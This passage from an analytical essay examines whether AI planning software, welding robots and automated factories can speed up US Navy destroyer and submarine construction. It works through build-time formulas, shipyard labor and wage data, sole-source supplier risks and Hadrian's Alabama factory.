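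The Navy's May 2026 shipbuilding plan repeated the figures from the trials, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Deploys Artificial Intelligence System to Accelerate Columbia and Virginia Submarine*. The plan calls for more yards and suppliers to adopt ShipOS by the end of 2026, and for production to reach two Virginia-class submarines and one Columbia a year by fiscal year 2031. Neither the announcement nor Army Recognition's account of the plan names a submarine that the Navy received sooner because of ShipOS.

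Submarine deliveries have improved, though. In November 2026 the Navy expected to receive the Arkansas and the Utah within two months, which would make four new Virginia-class submarines in 14 months (Gossrow (2026), in *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%*). All four were under construction long before ShipOS existed, and several late boats arriving close together does not show that the yards can keep up that pace. The hours worked on submarine construction rose by almost a third in a year, from 22 million. That should lead to more submarines eventually, but the increase reflects more labor as well as any gain from planning.

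Maintenance delays have also fallen, but reports of the same event disagree about when. Gossrow gives 1,400 days of delay in fiscal year 2024, 800 in 2025 and about 500 in 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Navy Says Submarine Maintenance Delays Fell Over 40% in FY26* notes that Breaking Defense reported 1,400 days in both 2024 and 2025, then 780 in 2026. Vice Admiral Gaucher claimed an improvement of more than 40%. Breaking Defense's figures fit that claim better, since a fall from 1,400 to 780 is 44%, while a fall from 800 to 500 is under 38%.

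Gaucher attributed much of this improvement to spare parts the Navy had bought over the previous few years. He also described faster ways of paying suppliers and said the time needed to certify some suppliers had fallen by up to 60%. Software may have helped with parts of this, but much of the benefit came from buying parts early and removing paperwork.

### The limit on what faster planning can save

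A simple formula shows how much a faster step can do for a whole project. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

whole project becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s) times faster.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If half the work becomes ten times faster, p is 0.5 and s is 10. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, which makes it about 1.8 times faster. Making that half infinitely fast would only make the project twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before.

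The next table applies the formula to a ship that now takes nine years.

| Share of build time that AI speeds up | Build time if that share becomes 10 times faster | Build time if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2 years | 8.1 years |
| 20% | 7.4 years | 7.2 years |
| 30% | 6.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 50% | 5.0 years | 4.5 years |

The two columns of results are close together because once a tool is ten times faster than people, more speed saves little time. The share of the schedule the tool can affect matters much more. In the Electric Boat trial, ShipOS made planning at least 960 times faster. If that kind of planning holds up a submarine for 2% of its ten-year schedule, ShipOS would save less than two and a half months.

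To bring a destroyer back to five years through faster thinking alone, AI would have to speed up half of the nine years tenfold. That is probably too much to expect, judging by the destroyer Ted Stevens, which took 39 months to reach first steel. If those months were all paperwork and AI did it ten times faster, the ship would still take 73 months, or just over six years. Some of those months were spent making equipment, so the real saving would be smaller.

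The 69 months after first steel also include a lot of waiting and rework. If better planning removed a quarter of that time as well, the total would fall to about 56 months, or 4.6 years. American yards built destroyers in about five years in the 2000s with much weaker software, so steelwork and welding do not require nine years. But those yards had more experienced workers and more suppliers, and today's yards would have to regain both or make up for them with software.

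### What five-year destroyers would do for the fleet

Under Little's law, average yearly output equals the number of ships in progress divided by the average time each takes to build. An industry with 18 destroyers in progress therefore finishes two a year if each takes nine years, and 3.6 a year, or 1.8 times as many, if each takes five.

The industry could build at most 1.8 times as many destroyers a year without room to work on more ships at once. The gain would be smaller if some of the time saved came from the years before construction. The yard would also need 1.8 times as many hours of labor a year if each destroyer took as much work as before. It could avoid part of that increase only if workers had previously spent the time saved on rework or waiting for parts.

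The Navy would also have to order more ships. If it kept ordering two destroyers a year, faster building would raise deliveries only until the yards had worked through their backlog. The fleet would get about eight destroyers up to four years earlier, and deliveries would then return to two a year. Labs estimates that the fleet, counting all types of ship, would have averaged 20 more ships in 2026–2030 if build times had not increased. That is about a quarter of China's current lead in battle force ships.

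The gain for submarines would be slightly smaller. If build times fell from ten years to six and production rose in proportion, the yards would build about 1.8 submarines a year instead of 1.1. That would still be short of the Navy's goal of two a year, which doesn't include the larger Columbia-class boats that the same yards have to build.

How much these gains matter depends on which gap they are meant to close. A rough tonnage comparison put China's recent warship output at 1.2 to 2.1 times America's. A gain of 1.8 times would remove most or all of that difference if it applied to every kind of combat ship and China did not speed up. The much-quoted ratio for all shipbuilding is 232, and the same gain would still leave China ahead by a factor of about 129. Good planning software could therefore help a great deal in a race to build destroyers but make almost no difference to the number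 of tankers each country can build.

### Whether AI would design simpler ships

The limit formula assumes that the physical work stays the same. People who expect more from AI can object that a better design would reduce that work. A very capable system might find a layout with fewer parts, shorter welds and equipment that workers can install early, which would save labor on every ship.

Senior Navy leaders already want ships designed to be easier to build, a quality they call producibility. Labs gives the example of a larger hull. In a tightly packed ship, pipes and cables have to bend around one another. With more room, they can run straighter and workers can install them in fewer hours. A routing program could test many hull sizes and show where extra steel would save the most labor.

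To include this in the formula, let r be the share of the physical work that remains after the redesign. The ship becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) × r + p ÷ s) times faster.

Suppose AI makes the work that fills 20% of the build time ten times faster, and a simpler design cuts the time for everything else by 30%. The first part then takes 2% of the original build time and the rest takes 56%, so a nine-year build takes 5.2 years. With the same AI but no simpler design, it would take 7.4 years. The 30% is only an illustration, but it shows that a labor-saving design can save more time than unlimited speed in planning.

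Commercial shipbuilding gives this argument some support. Oakley reports that commercial buyers and builders typically design and deliver large, complex ships within about four years of signing a contract. The Navy commonly needs more than a decade to get a new ship to the fleet. Merchant ships show what disciplined design can achieve, but they are easier to design and build because they do not have to survive missile hits or carry combat systems.

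The Navy is replacing the Constellation with a simpler frigate, FF(X). It uses the design of a Coast Guard cutter of about 4,500 tons and is about 40% smaller than the Constellation. Labs calculates that buying 80 of them instead of the 80 Constellation-class ships in the Navy's 2025 plan would mean building 264,000 fewer tons over 30 years. That is 8,800 tons a year, or about 7% of the naval tonnage under construction in 2024. Yards that do not build Navy ships today could also build the FF(X), though they would need time to learn how.

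The smaller ship can do less. According to Soha's *Ý tiếp tục chào bán FREMM cho Mỹ*, at least the first batch will have no vertical launch cells for missiles. In *Lost in the Small Surface Combatant Wilderness*, Eyer describes a retired captain asking senior officers in January 2026 how the frigate would differ from the littoral combat ship, and argues that they left the deeper question of its missions unanswered. The Navy made the ship easier to build mainly by cutting its capabilities, which did not require AI. AI would add something new if it could save as much labor without removing the weapons.

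AI design tools could also show a navy how much work each requirement would add before anyone signs a contract. An admiral who learned that one requirement would add 100,000 hours of work to every ship might drop it. The Navy would still make that decision, and it could also respond to easier construction by building bigger ships. Its planned battleship would displace at least 35,000 tons. Even 15 of them would total at least 525,000 tons, compared with 406,000 for the 28 large destroyers they are supposed to replace, so the yards could need more labor overall even if AI made the ships easier to build.

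A new class brings its own costs. In the 2000s the Navy stopped buying its standard destroyers to start the Zumwalt class, and the yards paid for new tools and training. The Navy then canceled most of the Zumwalts and went back to the old design. It ordered only four destroyers between 2006 and 2010, after generally ordering three a year. AI might lower the chance of choosing a bad design, but a yard would still have to build the first ship with workers who had never built one like it.

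Simpler designs would also arrive too late to help with most of the present backlog. The nine Virginia-class submarines that the Navy ordered in July 2026 already have a design, and changing it now would risk repeating the frigate's problems. AI can save time on these submarines mainly by improving schedules and warning earlier of missing parts. The new frigate could show results sooner because its design is based on a ship that Ingalls has already built. The Navy wants to launch the first one in 2028, which will be difficult if it adds requirements again.

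## Welders, other shipyard trades and robots

Even a yard with a perfect schedule needs welders, pipefitters and electricians to carry it out. American yards are short of experienced workers in these trades, and robots can make up for the shortage only where they can do jobs that people now do by hand.

### How many people build ships

Workforce totals are harder to compare than tonnage because countries differ in whether they count repair yards, suppliers and contract workers. Private American yards employ very roughly 100,000 people, many of whom repair ships. The industry has lost more than 70,000 jobs since 1975, and the number of active commercial yards has fallen by over 70%, according to OECD (2026).

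Japan's workforce and output allow a rough estimate of how many shipbuilding workers China has. The OECD puts Japan's shipbuilding workforce at about 71,000 in 2024, down from roughly 250,000 in the 1980s. The annual industry report from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, *2025 年船舶工业经济运行报告*, says Japanese yards completed 5.27 million compensated gross tons of ships in 2025 and Chinese yards completed 23.01 million. If Chinese workers were as productive as Japanese ones, China would need about 310,000 people to build those ships. The real number is probably higher, because yards with cheaper labor have less reason to use fewer workers, and China also needs workers to build warships.

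On this estimate, China has at least three times as many shipbuilders as the United States, which is far below the 232-to-1 ratio for tonnage. American yards use most of their labor on warships, which need far more hours per ton than bulk carriers.

### The hiring target

The Navy needs industry to hire about 250,000 skilled workers over the next decade to build and maintain submarines and surface ships, according to the Maritime Industrial Base Program's *Veterans Answer Call to Strengthen America’s Shipbuilding Force* (2025). That matches a Navy official's figure of 25,000 new trades workers a year, reported in Defense Daily's *Maritime Industrial Base Requires 25,000 New Trade Workers Annually, Navy Says*. McKinsey's *Helming a sea change* attributes a similar range, 200,000 to 250,000, to the US Department of Labor.

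Many of the 250,000 new workers would replace existing ones, so the industry would grow by less than that. Naval News' *US Navy Seeks to hire 250,000 New Dockyard Workers* reports that about a quarter of shipyard workers will be eligible to retire within five years. It also describes the target as a 150% increase on a 2023 estimate of 100,000. However, Defense Daily's *Navy Official Describes 100,000-Person Submarine Workforce Challenges* gives a figure of 100,000 for submarines alone, so much of the apparent increase may come from counting more kinds of ship.

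*The Navy's Missing Welders Are Stocking Shelves*, a 2026 War on the Rocks commentary, puts the yards' current shortage at 174,000 workers. The private yards seem to employ fewer people than that, so the figure can hardly mean unfilled jobs in those yards today. It presumably includes suppliers and future work.

How many people a yard has to hire depends heavily on how many leave:

yearly hires = planned growth + share who leave each year × size of workforce.

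A yard with 10,000 workers that wants to add 500 in a year has to hire 2,000 people if 15% leave, but only 1,500 if 10% leave. Keeping an experienced worker also saves the time others would spend training a replacement.

### Who leaves, and why

Labs reported in April 2026 that voluntary attrition, the share of workers who choose to leave each year, had fallen below 10% at Bath Iron Works and Electric Boat and to around 15% at Ingalls. The drop at Ingalls came before a new labor agreement there raised wages by 18% immediately and by roughly 40–45% over five years, depending on trade and performance.

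New workers leave much faster. Brett Seidle, then the Navy's acting acquisition chief, told the Senate in March 2025 that 50–60% of recruits across the yards quit in their first year. Overall attrition can still be much lower if recruits are a small share of the workforce. For example, a yard of 10,000 workers that loses half of its 1,000 recruits and 5% of everyone else loses 950 people, or 9.5%.

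Oakley gives preliminary findings from a study of the shipyard trades that GAO planned to publish in full later in 2026. Yards told GAO that low wages made it hard to hire and keep skilled people. Navy officials said newer workers often left for less physically demanding jobs that paid about the same. High living costs add to the problem in San Diego and the Northeast.

Whether shipyard work pays better depends on the alternative job. A Navy veteran with long experience of ship maintenance told American Homefront Project (2025) that an electrician could earn two or three times as much putting outlets in a house as installing cables on a ship. Seidle said shipyard jobs once paid three or four times as much as comparable work and now paid 1.2 to 1.4 times as much. But a cashier would still earn much more as a welder. War on the Rocks gives median pay of $33,180 for cashiers and $53,750 for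 welders in May 2025, and says an entry-level welder at Newport News starts near $57,000.

Raises have helped, though it is hard to tell by how much. According to the same commentary, the Navy's May 2026 shipbuilding plan credits higher wages at Electric Boat and Newport News with getting both yards to their required hiring rate for 2025 and cutting attrition by "two to five percent". A yard that used to lose 15% of its workers a year would now lose 10–13% if this means percentage points, but more than 14% if it means a percentage of the old rate. In the plan, the Navy presents government-funded raises as a possible model for future spending, according to The Washington Times (2026).

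A raise at one yard can also take workers from another. A yard that builds Coast Guard ships told GAO that it lost several workers in two weeks to a nearby shipyard that had raised wages with the Navy's help. In April 2025 HII, which owns Ingalls and Newport News, said it would hire fewer beginners and pay more for experienced workers. That makes sense for one company with ships to deliver, but it does little to increase the number of skilled workers in the country.

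Shipyards also compete for tradespeople with other industries, including data center construction (Maritime Reporter, 2026). Maritime Reporter cites an American Welding Society projection that the United States will need more than 320,000 new welding professionals by 2030. Building data centers for AI may therefore be making shipyards harder to staff, at least until AI leads to robots that can do some of the work.

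Canceled orders drive workers away too. Labs notes that Fincantieri laid off a small number of workers in December 2025, after the Navy canceled most of its Constellation frigates. An order for four landing ships followed in February 2026, but a welder who has already found another job may not return. Raising productivity with software won't fix this, but the Navy could help by ordering ships at a steady rate.

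### How long it takes to train a shipbuilder

A beginner can learn basic welding in months. The Navy supports a four-month course in Danville, Virginia, that covers tuition, housing and transport but not lost wages, so a cashier on median pay who left work to attend would give up about $11,000. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the Navy should pay people during 8 to 15 weeks of training, scheduled around their existing jobs. The evidence for this kind of program is mixed. WorkAdvance tested four programs that trained people for a particular industry and placed them in jobs. After ten years, one had raised earnings by 32% and the other three showed no effect.

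Becoming fully skilled takes years, and an apprenticeship in a trade such as pipefitting usually lasts four or five. A pipefitter has to read drawings, cut and bend pipe to fit the compartment as built, and know what to do when the drawing doesn't match the steel. The president of Newport News has said that people who last the first year can double their starting wage within two years, which suggests that they become much more useful.

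Work on a nuclear ship requires further qualification. Welders have to pass test welds on the kinds of metal and joint, and in the positions, that the job involves, and yards have to run background checks before giving them access. An experienced pipeline welder therefore cannot start on a submarine's reactor piping in the first week.

Training capacity is limited as well. The Apprentice School at Newport News has trained shipbuilders since 1919 and takes about 200 a year, while the Navy official estimated the industry's needs at 25,000. Yards also need experienced workers to supervise beginners, but they are losing those workers to retirement. AI tutors and simulators could shorten classroom training and give trainees more feedback, but trainees would still need many hours of practice with real metal.

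### What a welding robot does

An arc welder joins two steel plates by running an electric current across a small gap between a metal wire and the plates. The heat melts the wire and the edges of the plates into a pool, which joins the plates as it cools. A gas usually shields the pool from the air. The welder must keep the torch at the right distance and angle and move it at a steady speed while watching the molten metal.

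Path Robotics, an American company, sells shipyards robotic welding systems that work from a three-dimensional design showing where to weld and to what specification, according to TechTarget's *Physical AI, robotics revive lagging U.S. shipbuilding*. With older robots, a person has to program each movement or guide the arm through it, which is worthwhile only if the yard will make the same part many times.

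The robot then has to find the actual joint. Steel plates warp when workers cut and heat them, so the joint may be several millimeters from its position in the model. Many robots shine a line of laser light across the joint and photograph it from an angle. The line bends where the plates meet, and software uses the bend to calculate the joint's position and the width of any gap.

The robot then plans a path that lets the torch reach every point at a suitable angle without the arm hitting a stiffener or trapping its cable. The order of the welds matters because each one shrinks as it cools and pulls on the plate. Welding alternate sides, or working outwards from the middle, can keep a panel flatter.

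During welding, sensors measure the current and voltage, and some robots also watch the joint with a camera or laser. If the gap widens, the robot has to supply more metal. Ignoring metal lost as spatter,

travel speed = wire feed speed × cross-section of wire ÷ cross-section of weld.

If wire 1.2 mm thick feeds at 10 meters a minute, the torch can lay a weld with a triangular cross-section of 18 square millimeters at about 63 centimeters a minute. If a gap raises the cross-section to 24 square millimeters, the torch has to slow to about 47 centimeters a minute to fill the joint. A robot that follows its original program exactly would leave a weak weld there.

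Finally, the yard inspects the weld. A camera or laser scanner can measure the surface and find missing metal, but finding hidden cracks and holes requires ultrasound or X-rays. If a weld fails, a worker has to grind it out and start again. Yards therefore care as much about first-pass yield, the share of welds that pass without repair, as about speed. Andy Lonsberry, who runs Path Robotics, says submarine welding has some of the highest hurdles for first-pass yield.

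### Flat panels and crowded compartments

A ship's decks and sides consist largely of flat steel with long, straight stiffeners welded to it. These panels suit machines well because they lie on a workshop floor, where gravity holds the molten metal in place, and an overhead frame can carry a robot along the whole seam. A yard that has made panels this way for years will save less from robots with more AI than a yard that welds them by hand.

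An engine room is much harder for a welding robot. Many of the welds are short, and the joints may be overhead, behind a pipe or inside a corner that the robot can reach from only one direction. The robot's cables and gas hoses have to follow it through the hatches. Small errors also add up as workers join panels into blocks, so the finished compartment differs from its digital model.

Short welds are a problem for robots because they take time to set up. Suppose a robot needs 15 minutes to move into position and find the joint, and then welds 50 centimeters a minute, while a person needs two minutes to get ready and averages 20 centimeters a minute, including pauses.

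| Job | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| One straight seam of 12 meters | 39 minutes | 62 minutes |
| One bracket with 50 centimeters of weld | 16 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

With these illustrative times, a robot that moved itself and found joints within a minute would weld the bracket in two minutes, faster than the person. It would need better perception and planning, which AI could provide, but not a hotter arc or a stronger arm.

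Under the 1-3-8 rule, jobs take longest on the assembled ship, so robots that stay in the workshop mainly save time where jobs are already quickest. They can still help indirectly by finishing blocks on time, which lets fitters install more equipment before the blocks leave the shop.

### HII's robots

HII has set up a program called High-Yield Production Robotics with Path Robotics and GrayMatter Robotics, whose robots prepare and finish surfaces. The program aims to automate welding, assembly, surface preparation, inspection and painting. One of Path's machines is a robot dog that carries a welding torch. Lonsberry says the machines plan and carry out their work without a person controlling them.

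HII has more modest expectations. Sean Cassady, its director of operations and technology strategy, told TechTarget that robots would free skilled workers for jobs automation still can't do, such as outfitting and final assembly. He said this would happen "if we get to the point where HYPR [the robotics program] is successful", which suggests that HII does not yet regard the robots as proven.

HII reports that its shipbuilding production rose 14% in 2025, and it aims for another 15% in 2026, which would bring the total rise to 31%. Its chief executive credited a pay rise at Newport News in summer 2025 with bringing in more experienced workers and reducing attrition, so better hiring and retention may explain much of the growth. HII does not attribute the growth to robots. Measuring their effect separately would require the labor hours per meter of accepted weld before and after a yard installed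 them, which HII has not given for its new program.

### Korean, Japanese and Chinese yards

South Korean yards build some of the world's most complex merchant ships and are trying to automate more. HD Korea Shipbuilding, part of the HD Hyundai group, says AI-guided robots can handle irregular jobs that conventional machines could not. HD Hyundai is also working with the German company Siemens to link design, planning and production through one flow of data. Siemens says the project should make up for a shortage of skilled workers such as welders and remove waiting time between stages.

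These are aims, and Korean yards still need workers. Lloyd's List's *China’s shipbuilding outlook stable but labour shortages remain* reports that South Korea has brought in shipbuilding workers from overseas, which has caused tension with unions. Like American yards, Korean yards have laid off workers in bad years, in their case after repeated financial crises at the three largest builders.

Japan's government wants to double shipbuilding capacity to 18 million gross tons by 2035 and raise productivity by 25%, with help from AI and robots, according to Marina Civil's *China maintains shipbuilding dominance as rivals pursue strategic shifts*. If productivity means output per worker and yards use all the new capacity, they would need 1.6 times as many workers, or about 114,000 instead of 71,000. The government therefore seems to see robots as a useful addition to a larger workforce.

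China also has labor shortages. In January 2023 its shipbuilding association reported that the yards had lost many contract workers during the pandemic and that attendance was low, according to Kuehne+Nagel (2023). Lloyd's List reports that the later slump in Chinese property construction gave the yards only temporary relief from the labor shortage.

Chinese yards have responded partly by automating. In 2025 the leading ones added robot lines that cut steel bars and profiles, automated coating lines, and welding robots that can switch between different parts. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology says these greatly increased efficiency but gives no percentage. It does report that China's second large cruise ship is 20% more efficient to build than the first. Workers generally get faster when they repeat a design, so that gain is poor evidence of how much the robots alone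 helped.

Chinese yards completed 23.01 million compensated gross tons in 2025, according to the ministry, just above the previous record of 22.86 million set in 2011. The industry had far more active yards in 2011, so output per yard has risen a great deal. Mergers, bigger docks and the closure of weak yards must account for some of the increase, and the ministry's figures do not separate their effect from that of automation.

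Individual yards could provide better evidence. Xinneng Shipbuilding has put welding robots in the workshop where it makes ship sections and plans to compare them with manual work, according to *Xinneng Shipbuilding Deploys Advanced Welding Robots in Section Workshop*. It will track weld quality and overall equipment effectiveness, a common factory measure:

effectiveness = share of planned time running × share of full speed × share of good output.

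A robot that runs 80% of the time at 90% of full speed, with 95% of its welds passing inspection, would score 68%. The measure is useful because a demonstration usually shows a robot's speed but not how often it stops.

Jiangnan Shipyard, which built the aircraft carrier Fujian, has helped to automate a different job, bringing large sections together accurately. *Shanghai Honors Breakthrough Technology That Speeds Ship and Rocket Assembly* (Jin, 2026) reports that a team led by Shanghai Jiao Tong University won the city's highest science award for the technology, which is said to shorten construction significantly. Accurate joining could save more time than the lifting, because workers would have to trim and reweld fewer edges.

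### How much labor automatic welding could save

Hiring estimates give a rough idea of welding's share of the work. McKinsey's *Anchoring maritime talent* estimates that the American industry will need up to 20,000 welders, cutters, solderers and brazers by 2033, or 8–10% of the 200,000 to 250,000 people it may need overall. That total includes managers and suppliers, so welding probably makes up a larger share of the hours spent on the ship itself. A reasonable range for a warship is 10–30% of those hours. Densely packed ships are near the lower end because fitting pipes, cables and equipment takes so much of the time.

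The labor saved depends on how much of the welding robots can reach and how many people they still need:

share of hours saved = welding's share × share of welding done by robots × labor saved on those welds.

The table assumes that robots do half the welding and that one person can supervise enough of them to save three-quarters of the labor on those welds. It applies that saving to the nearly 29 million hours American workers spent on submarine construction in 2026, counting 1,800 hours a year as one full-time job.

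| Welding's share of labor hours | Hours saved | Full-time submarine jobs saved | Hours saved if all welding needed no labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 600 | 10% |
| 20% | 7.5% | 1,200 | 20% |
| 30% | 11% | 1,800 | 30% |

Saving the work of 1,200 people would help an industry that is short of welders, and it would probably cost less than training that many people. But the Navy's 2025 plan would increase the submarine tonnage under construction by about 70% by 2031, according to Labs. To do that much more work with the same number of people, yards would have to cut the hours per ton by 41%. Welding robots could not achieve that cut alone, even if they did every weld without any human labor.

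The effect on build time is harder to predict. By the limit formula, speeding up a step can save at most the time that step adds to the schedule. A few robots could speed up the whole yard if welding blocks is the bottleneck, but if welded blocks are already waiting for valves or pipefitters, faster welding would only make them wait longer.

Robots could also save labor by making parts more accurate. A robot puts a similar amount of heat into each weld, so panels bend more predictably and blocks fit together with less cutting. The benefit could be large in a yard with many inexperienced welders and small in one that already has good workers and tools.

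### General-purpose robots

All these limits come from automating one trade at a time. A robot that could climb a ladder, carry a pipe, use ordinary tools and learn new jobs from a few examples could also work in outfitting and final assembly, where most of the difficult labor is. It would not need a ship designed around it, because shipbuilders already leave room for people to work.

Such robots would have big advantages over new recruits. A yard has to train each pipefitter for years, but it could copy a skill from one robot to all the others in minutes. Robots also wouldn't quit in their first year, as some recruits do, and they could work longer hours. A robot that worked 20 hours a day for 350 days a year would work 7,000 hours, compared with 1,800 for a full-time employee. Even at half a person's speed, it would do the work of almost two people, so about 13,000 robots could do the work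 of the 25,000 people the Navy wants the industry to hire each year.

People who expect fast progress can reasonably argue that today's welding robots are a poor guide to what later ones could do. The arms and torches are already good enough for many jobs. The robots are limited mostly by how well they see, plan and handle surprises, and AI has been improving quickly at tasks of that kind. Lonsberry wants his company's system to become a "superhuman" welder by learning, and the same approach might work for other trades.

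Those who expect slower progress can point to the constraints of shipyard work. A compartment with room for two people does not gain much from ten robots. The robots would have to work for months around heat, dust, wet steel and loose cables without constant repairs. On a nuclear ship, the yard would also need proof that their work was safe. Software can copy a skill to other robots instantly, but the Navy would still want test welds and inspections before it let those robots work on a submarine's hull.

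Robots for these jobs were still at an early stage in shipyards in late 2026. In September, the Jiangsu provincial government's *Match-making Event Held for Shipbuilding Enterprises and Robot Manufacturers* (2026) described six builders, including New Times and Yangzijiang, presenting their requirements for "embodied-AI" robots, which combine a physical machine with AI that can perceive and act. Eight robot companies offered solutions, and the discussions covered welding, painting and inspecting cabins. Jiangsu is one of the world's main shipbuilding regions, so the event shows real demand, but it also suggests that these builders did not yet have such robots working throughout their yards.

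American officials also plan to keep relying on people. In January 2026, John Phelan, then Secretary of the Navy, said that AI and automation do not replace the workforce. "Systems don't build ships. People do," he said, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Secretary of the Navy John Phelan says shipbuilders must hire 250,000*. That is a good description of shipyards in 2026, but it may not hold in the 2030s.

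A yard that hires an apprentice pipefitter in late 2026 will have a skilled one around 2031. If capable robots arrive before then, the yard will have spent more on training than it needed to, but it will have someone who can check and correct the robots' work. If the yard stops hiring apprentices and the robots come late, it will be short of pipefitters for several years, with fewer experienced people left to teach new ones.

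## Suppliers of engines, reactor parts and castings

Warship yards buy most of their machinery and electronics from other companies, some of which are the Navy's only supplier of a particular part. When one of these companies falls behind, a yard with a free building position and plenty of skilled workers can still run out of work to give them until the parts arrive.

### Parts with only one maker

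Four gas turbines, jet engines adapted for ships, drive the destroyer Ted Stevens. Their output shafts turn at about 3,600 revolutions a minute and the propellers at fewer than 200, so large reduction gears slow the rotation. The gear teeth must fit together precisely, because a rough gear wears out sooner and makes noise that a submarine can hear.

Most large merchant ships don't need propulsion turbines or gears, because a big, slow diesel engine turns the propeller directly. A boom in tanker building would therefore do little to create new makers of the naval versions. The rest of a warship's equipment is just as specialized. GE Aerospace makes the destroyer's turbines, Raytheon its SPY-6 radar and Lockheed Martin its missile launchers. BWX Technologies alone makes the reactors for American submarines and aircraft carriers.

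About 70% of the companies that supply critical submarine components have no competitor, according to Labs. He warns that trouble at one of these suppliers could disrupt the construction of a submarine, and that the supplier might struggle to produce more if the Navy ordered more boats.

The more parts a vessel needs, the more likely it is that at least one will arrive late. Suppose a submarine needs 100 critical parts and each has a 99% chance of arriving on time. If delays at different suppliers are unrelated, the chance that all 100 arrive on time is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The yard can work around some late parts, but it cannot switch suppliers when only one company makes the part.

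Valves are a particular problem. Kirsten Riesbeck of the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts for the armed forces, describes long lead times and a falling share of on-time deliveries. She says companies may decline to quote a price for certain valves, which leaves a few vendors with more orders than they can handle. In April 2026 a Navy engineering center was looking for submarine hydraulic manifolds, the metal blocks that direct fluid through the hydraulic system, and their valves. Govly's *Sources Sought* (2026) lists Sargent Aerospace & Defense as the exclusive source.

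Other companies have good reasons to stay out of this business. The Navy buys small numbers, its orders change from year to year, and a new supplier has to pass expensive tests before it can sell anything. In ExecutiveBiz's *Hanwha Defense USA's Mike Smith on US Shipbuilding* (2026), Smith, the shipbuilder's chief operating officer, warns that some existing suppliers might also leave because Navy work is only a small part of their business.

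### A late valve

When officials announced ShipOS, they gave the example of a valve that takes 12 months to deliver. The table divides those 12 months into steps, but the split is only illustrative because lead times vary widely between valves.

| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Contract and drawings | 1 |
| Waiting for a foundry and casting the body | 5 |
| Waiting for a machine | 2 |
| Machining and assembly | 1 |
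| Pressure tests, inspection and records | 2 |
| Shipping and checks at the yard | 1 |
| Total | 12 |

The yard orders the valve 13 months ahead, which leaves a month to spare. In the sixth month, an X-ray shows a hole inside the casting, where the metal shrank as it cooled. The foundry can weld small holes shut, but this one is too large, so the foundry has to wait for another slot to pour a new casting. That adds four months, and the valve arrives three months late.

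By then the block has become part of the submarine, so fitting the valve takes about eight times as long as it would have in the workshop. The yard also cannot fill and test the hydraulic system until the valve is in place. The submarine may lose no time if the workers have enough to do elsewhere, but it could fall three months behind if the hydraulic test is the next step in the longest chain of jobs.

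The yard could instead take a valve meant for the next submarine. That protects the first boat's schedule but leaves the next boat without one.

### More than $10 billion and no estimate of the total

The Defense Department has invested more than $10 billion since fiscal year 2018 in the companies that build submarines and make their parts. Oakley told Congress in April 2026 that the department does not know how much more it will need to reach its goal of two Virginia-class submarines and one Columbia a year. Navy officials said the total would be significantly higher than what they had requested so far, but they worried that a long-term analysis would take time away from current priorities.

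The department based its recent requests on two studies. GAO assessed both against five elements of a sound economic analysis, such as comparing alternatives and testing assumptions, and found that neither met any of them.

It is also hard to tell what the money has bought. GAO asked for the files on the 15 most expensive investments, and only a few included a measurement from before the investment, an expected result, and a record of progress towards it. A $254 million investment in facilities at a submarine builder had no record of the monthly or quarterly monitoring that officials said they carried out. The department also gave GAO a list of all its investments since 2018, which described the scope and impact of a $700,000 investment as "to be determined".

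Because its records are poor, the Navy cannot easily learn which projects worked, so it may spend the next billion dollars on the wrong machines. The money already spent was not necessarily wasted, since a new furnace or testing machine can take years to affect submarine deliveries and many of these projects are recent. Labs reports that delays to destroyers and Virginia-class submarines grew slightly between 2025 and 2026 despite the spending.

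Better data software could help here. The Navy took several months to give GAO a list of its investments because it kept the records in different systems. Officials now plan a single dashboard for more than 1,300 projects. Software could match each project to the parts it was supposed to speed up, but only if someone recorded how late those parts were before the project began.

### The automated factory in Alabama

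The best-known attempt to make submarine parts with AI and robots is Factory 4 in Cherokee, Alabama, a town of about 1,000 people. Hadrian, a young manufacturing company, opened the 2.2-million-square-foot (about 20-hectare) factory in a former railcar plant on March 20, 2026. Hadrian's Opus software is supposed to run the machines and guide workers through welding, machining, assembly, inspection and testing.

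Defense One's *Navy bets $900M on automated factories to boost submarine production* (2026) reports that the $2.4 billion often given as the cost of Factory 4 covers three facilities, of which Factory 4 is the first. More than $1.5 billion is private capital and $900 million comes from the Navy. *New shipbuilding entrants secure US navy work commitments* (Fabey) quotes John Phelan, then Secretary of the Navy, as saying that Hadrian's money "comes in first" and the Navy's follows. The share for Alabama alone is unclear, though *Hadrian starts hiring at the Shoals submarine plant* (Everett, 2026) mentions a $360 million production facility that the company is building on the site.

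The most striking claim about the project is that the American submarine program is 70 million labor hours short. It appears in Briefly's *The Navy's AI bet to fix its submarine bottleneck*, a summary of a Fast Company article that does not name the speaker. The number seems to be a garbled version of one that Vice Admiral Gaucher gave a conference in March 2026. He said a Virginia-class submarine takes about 13 million hours to build, or 18 million with the extra missile section, and a Columbia takes 34 million. Two of the larger Virginias and one Columbia therefore need

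2 × 18 million + 34 million = 70 million hours.

Gaucher's figure of 70 million hours covers all the work needed in a year at the Navy's target rate. American workers spent nearly 29 million hours on submarine construction in 2026, so the shortfall is closer to 41 million hours, if both figures cover the same kinds of work. That is still a year's work for about 23,000 full-time workers.

Hadrian aims to automate 80% of the work at the factory, according to Defense One. Briefly's version is 80–90% of "the key efforts that are really complicated", which is more ambitious because complicated work is usually the hardest to automate. Chris Power, Hadrian's founder and chief executive, says automation can make a factory five to ten times more productive. That is consistent with the automation goal, because if machines take over 80% of the labor and need no supervision, the same number of people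 can produce five times as much, or ten times as much at 90%. Any time workers spend fixing or supervising the robots would reduce the gain.

If Power is right, a thousand employees at the factory would work about 1.8 million hours a year and produce as much as ordinary workers do in 9–18 million hours, or 22–44% of the shortfall. But Gaucher's figures may not include hours worked at suppliers. If they don't, the factory would reduce his 70 million hours only by making parts that the shipyards now make themselves. The U.S. Navy expects some of this, predicting in *Advanced Shipbuilding 'Factory of the Future' Opens in Alabama* (2026) that the plant will free the submarine yards to concentrate on larger sections.

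Hadrian (2026) also says that Opus will let people with little manufacturing experience become fully productive within 30 days. An apprenticeship in a shipyard trade takes four or five years, though running an automated machine requires a much narrower set of skills than fitting pipes in an engine room.

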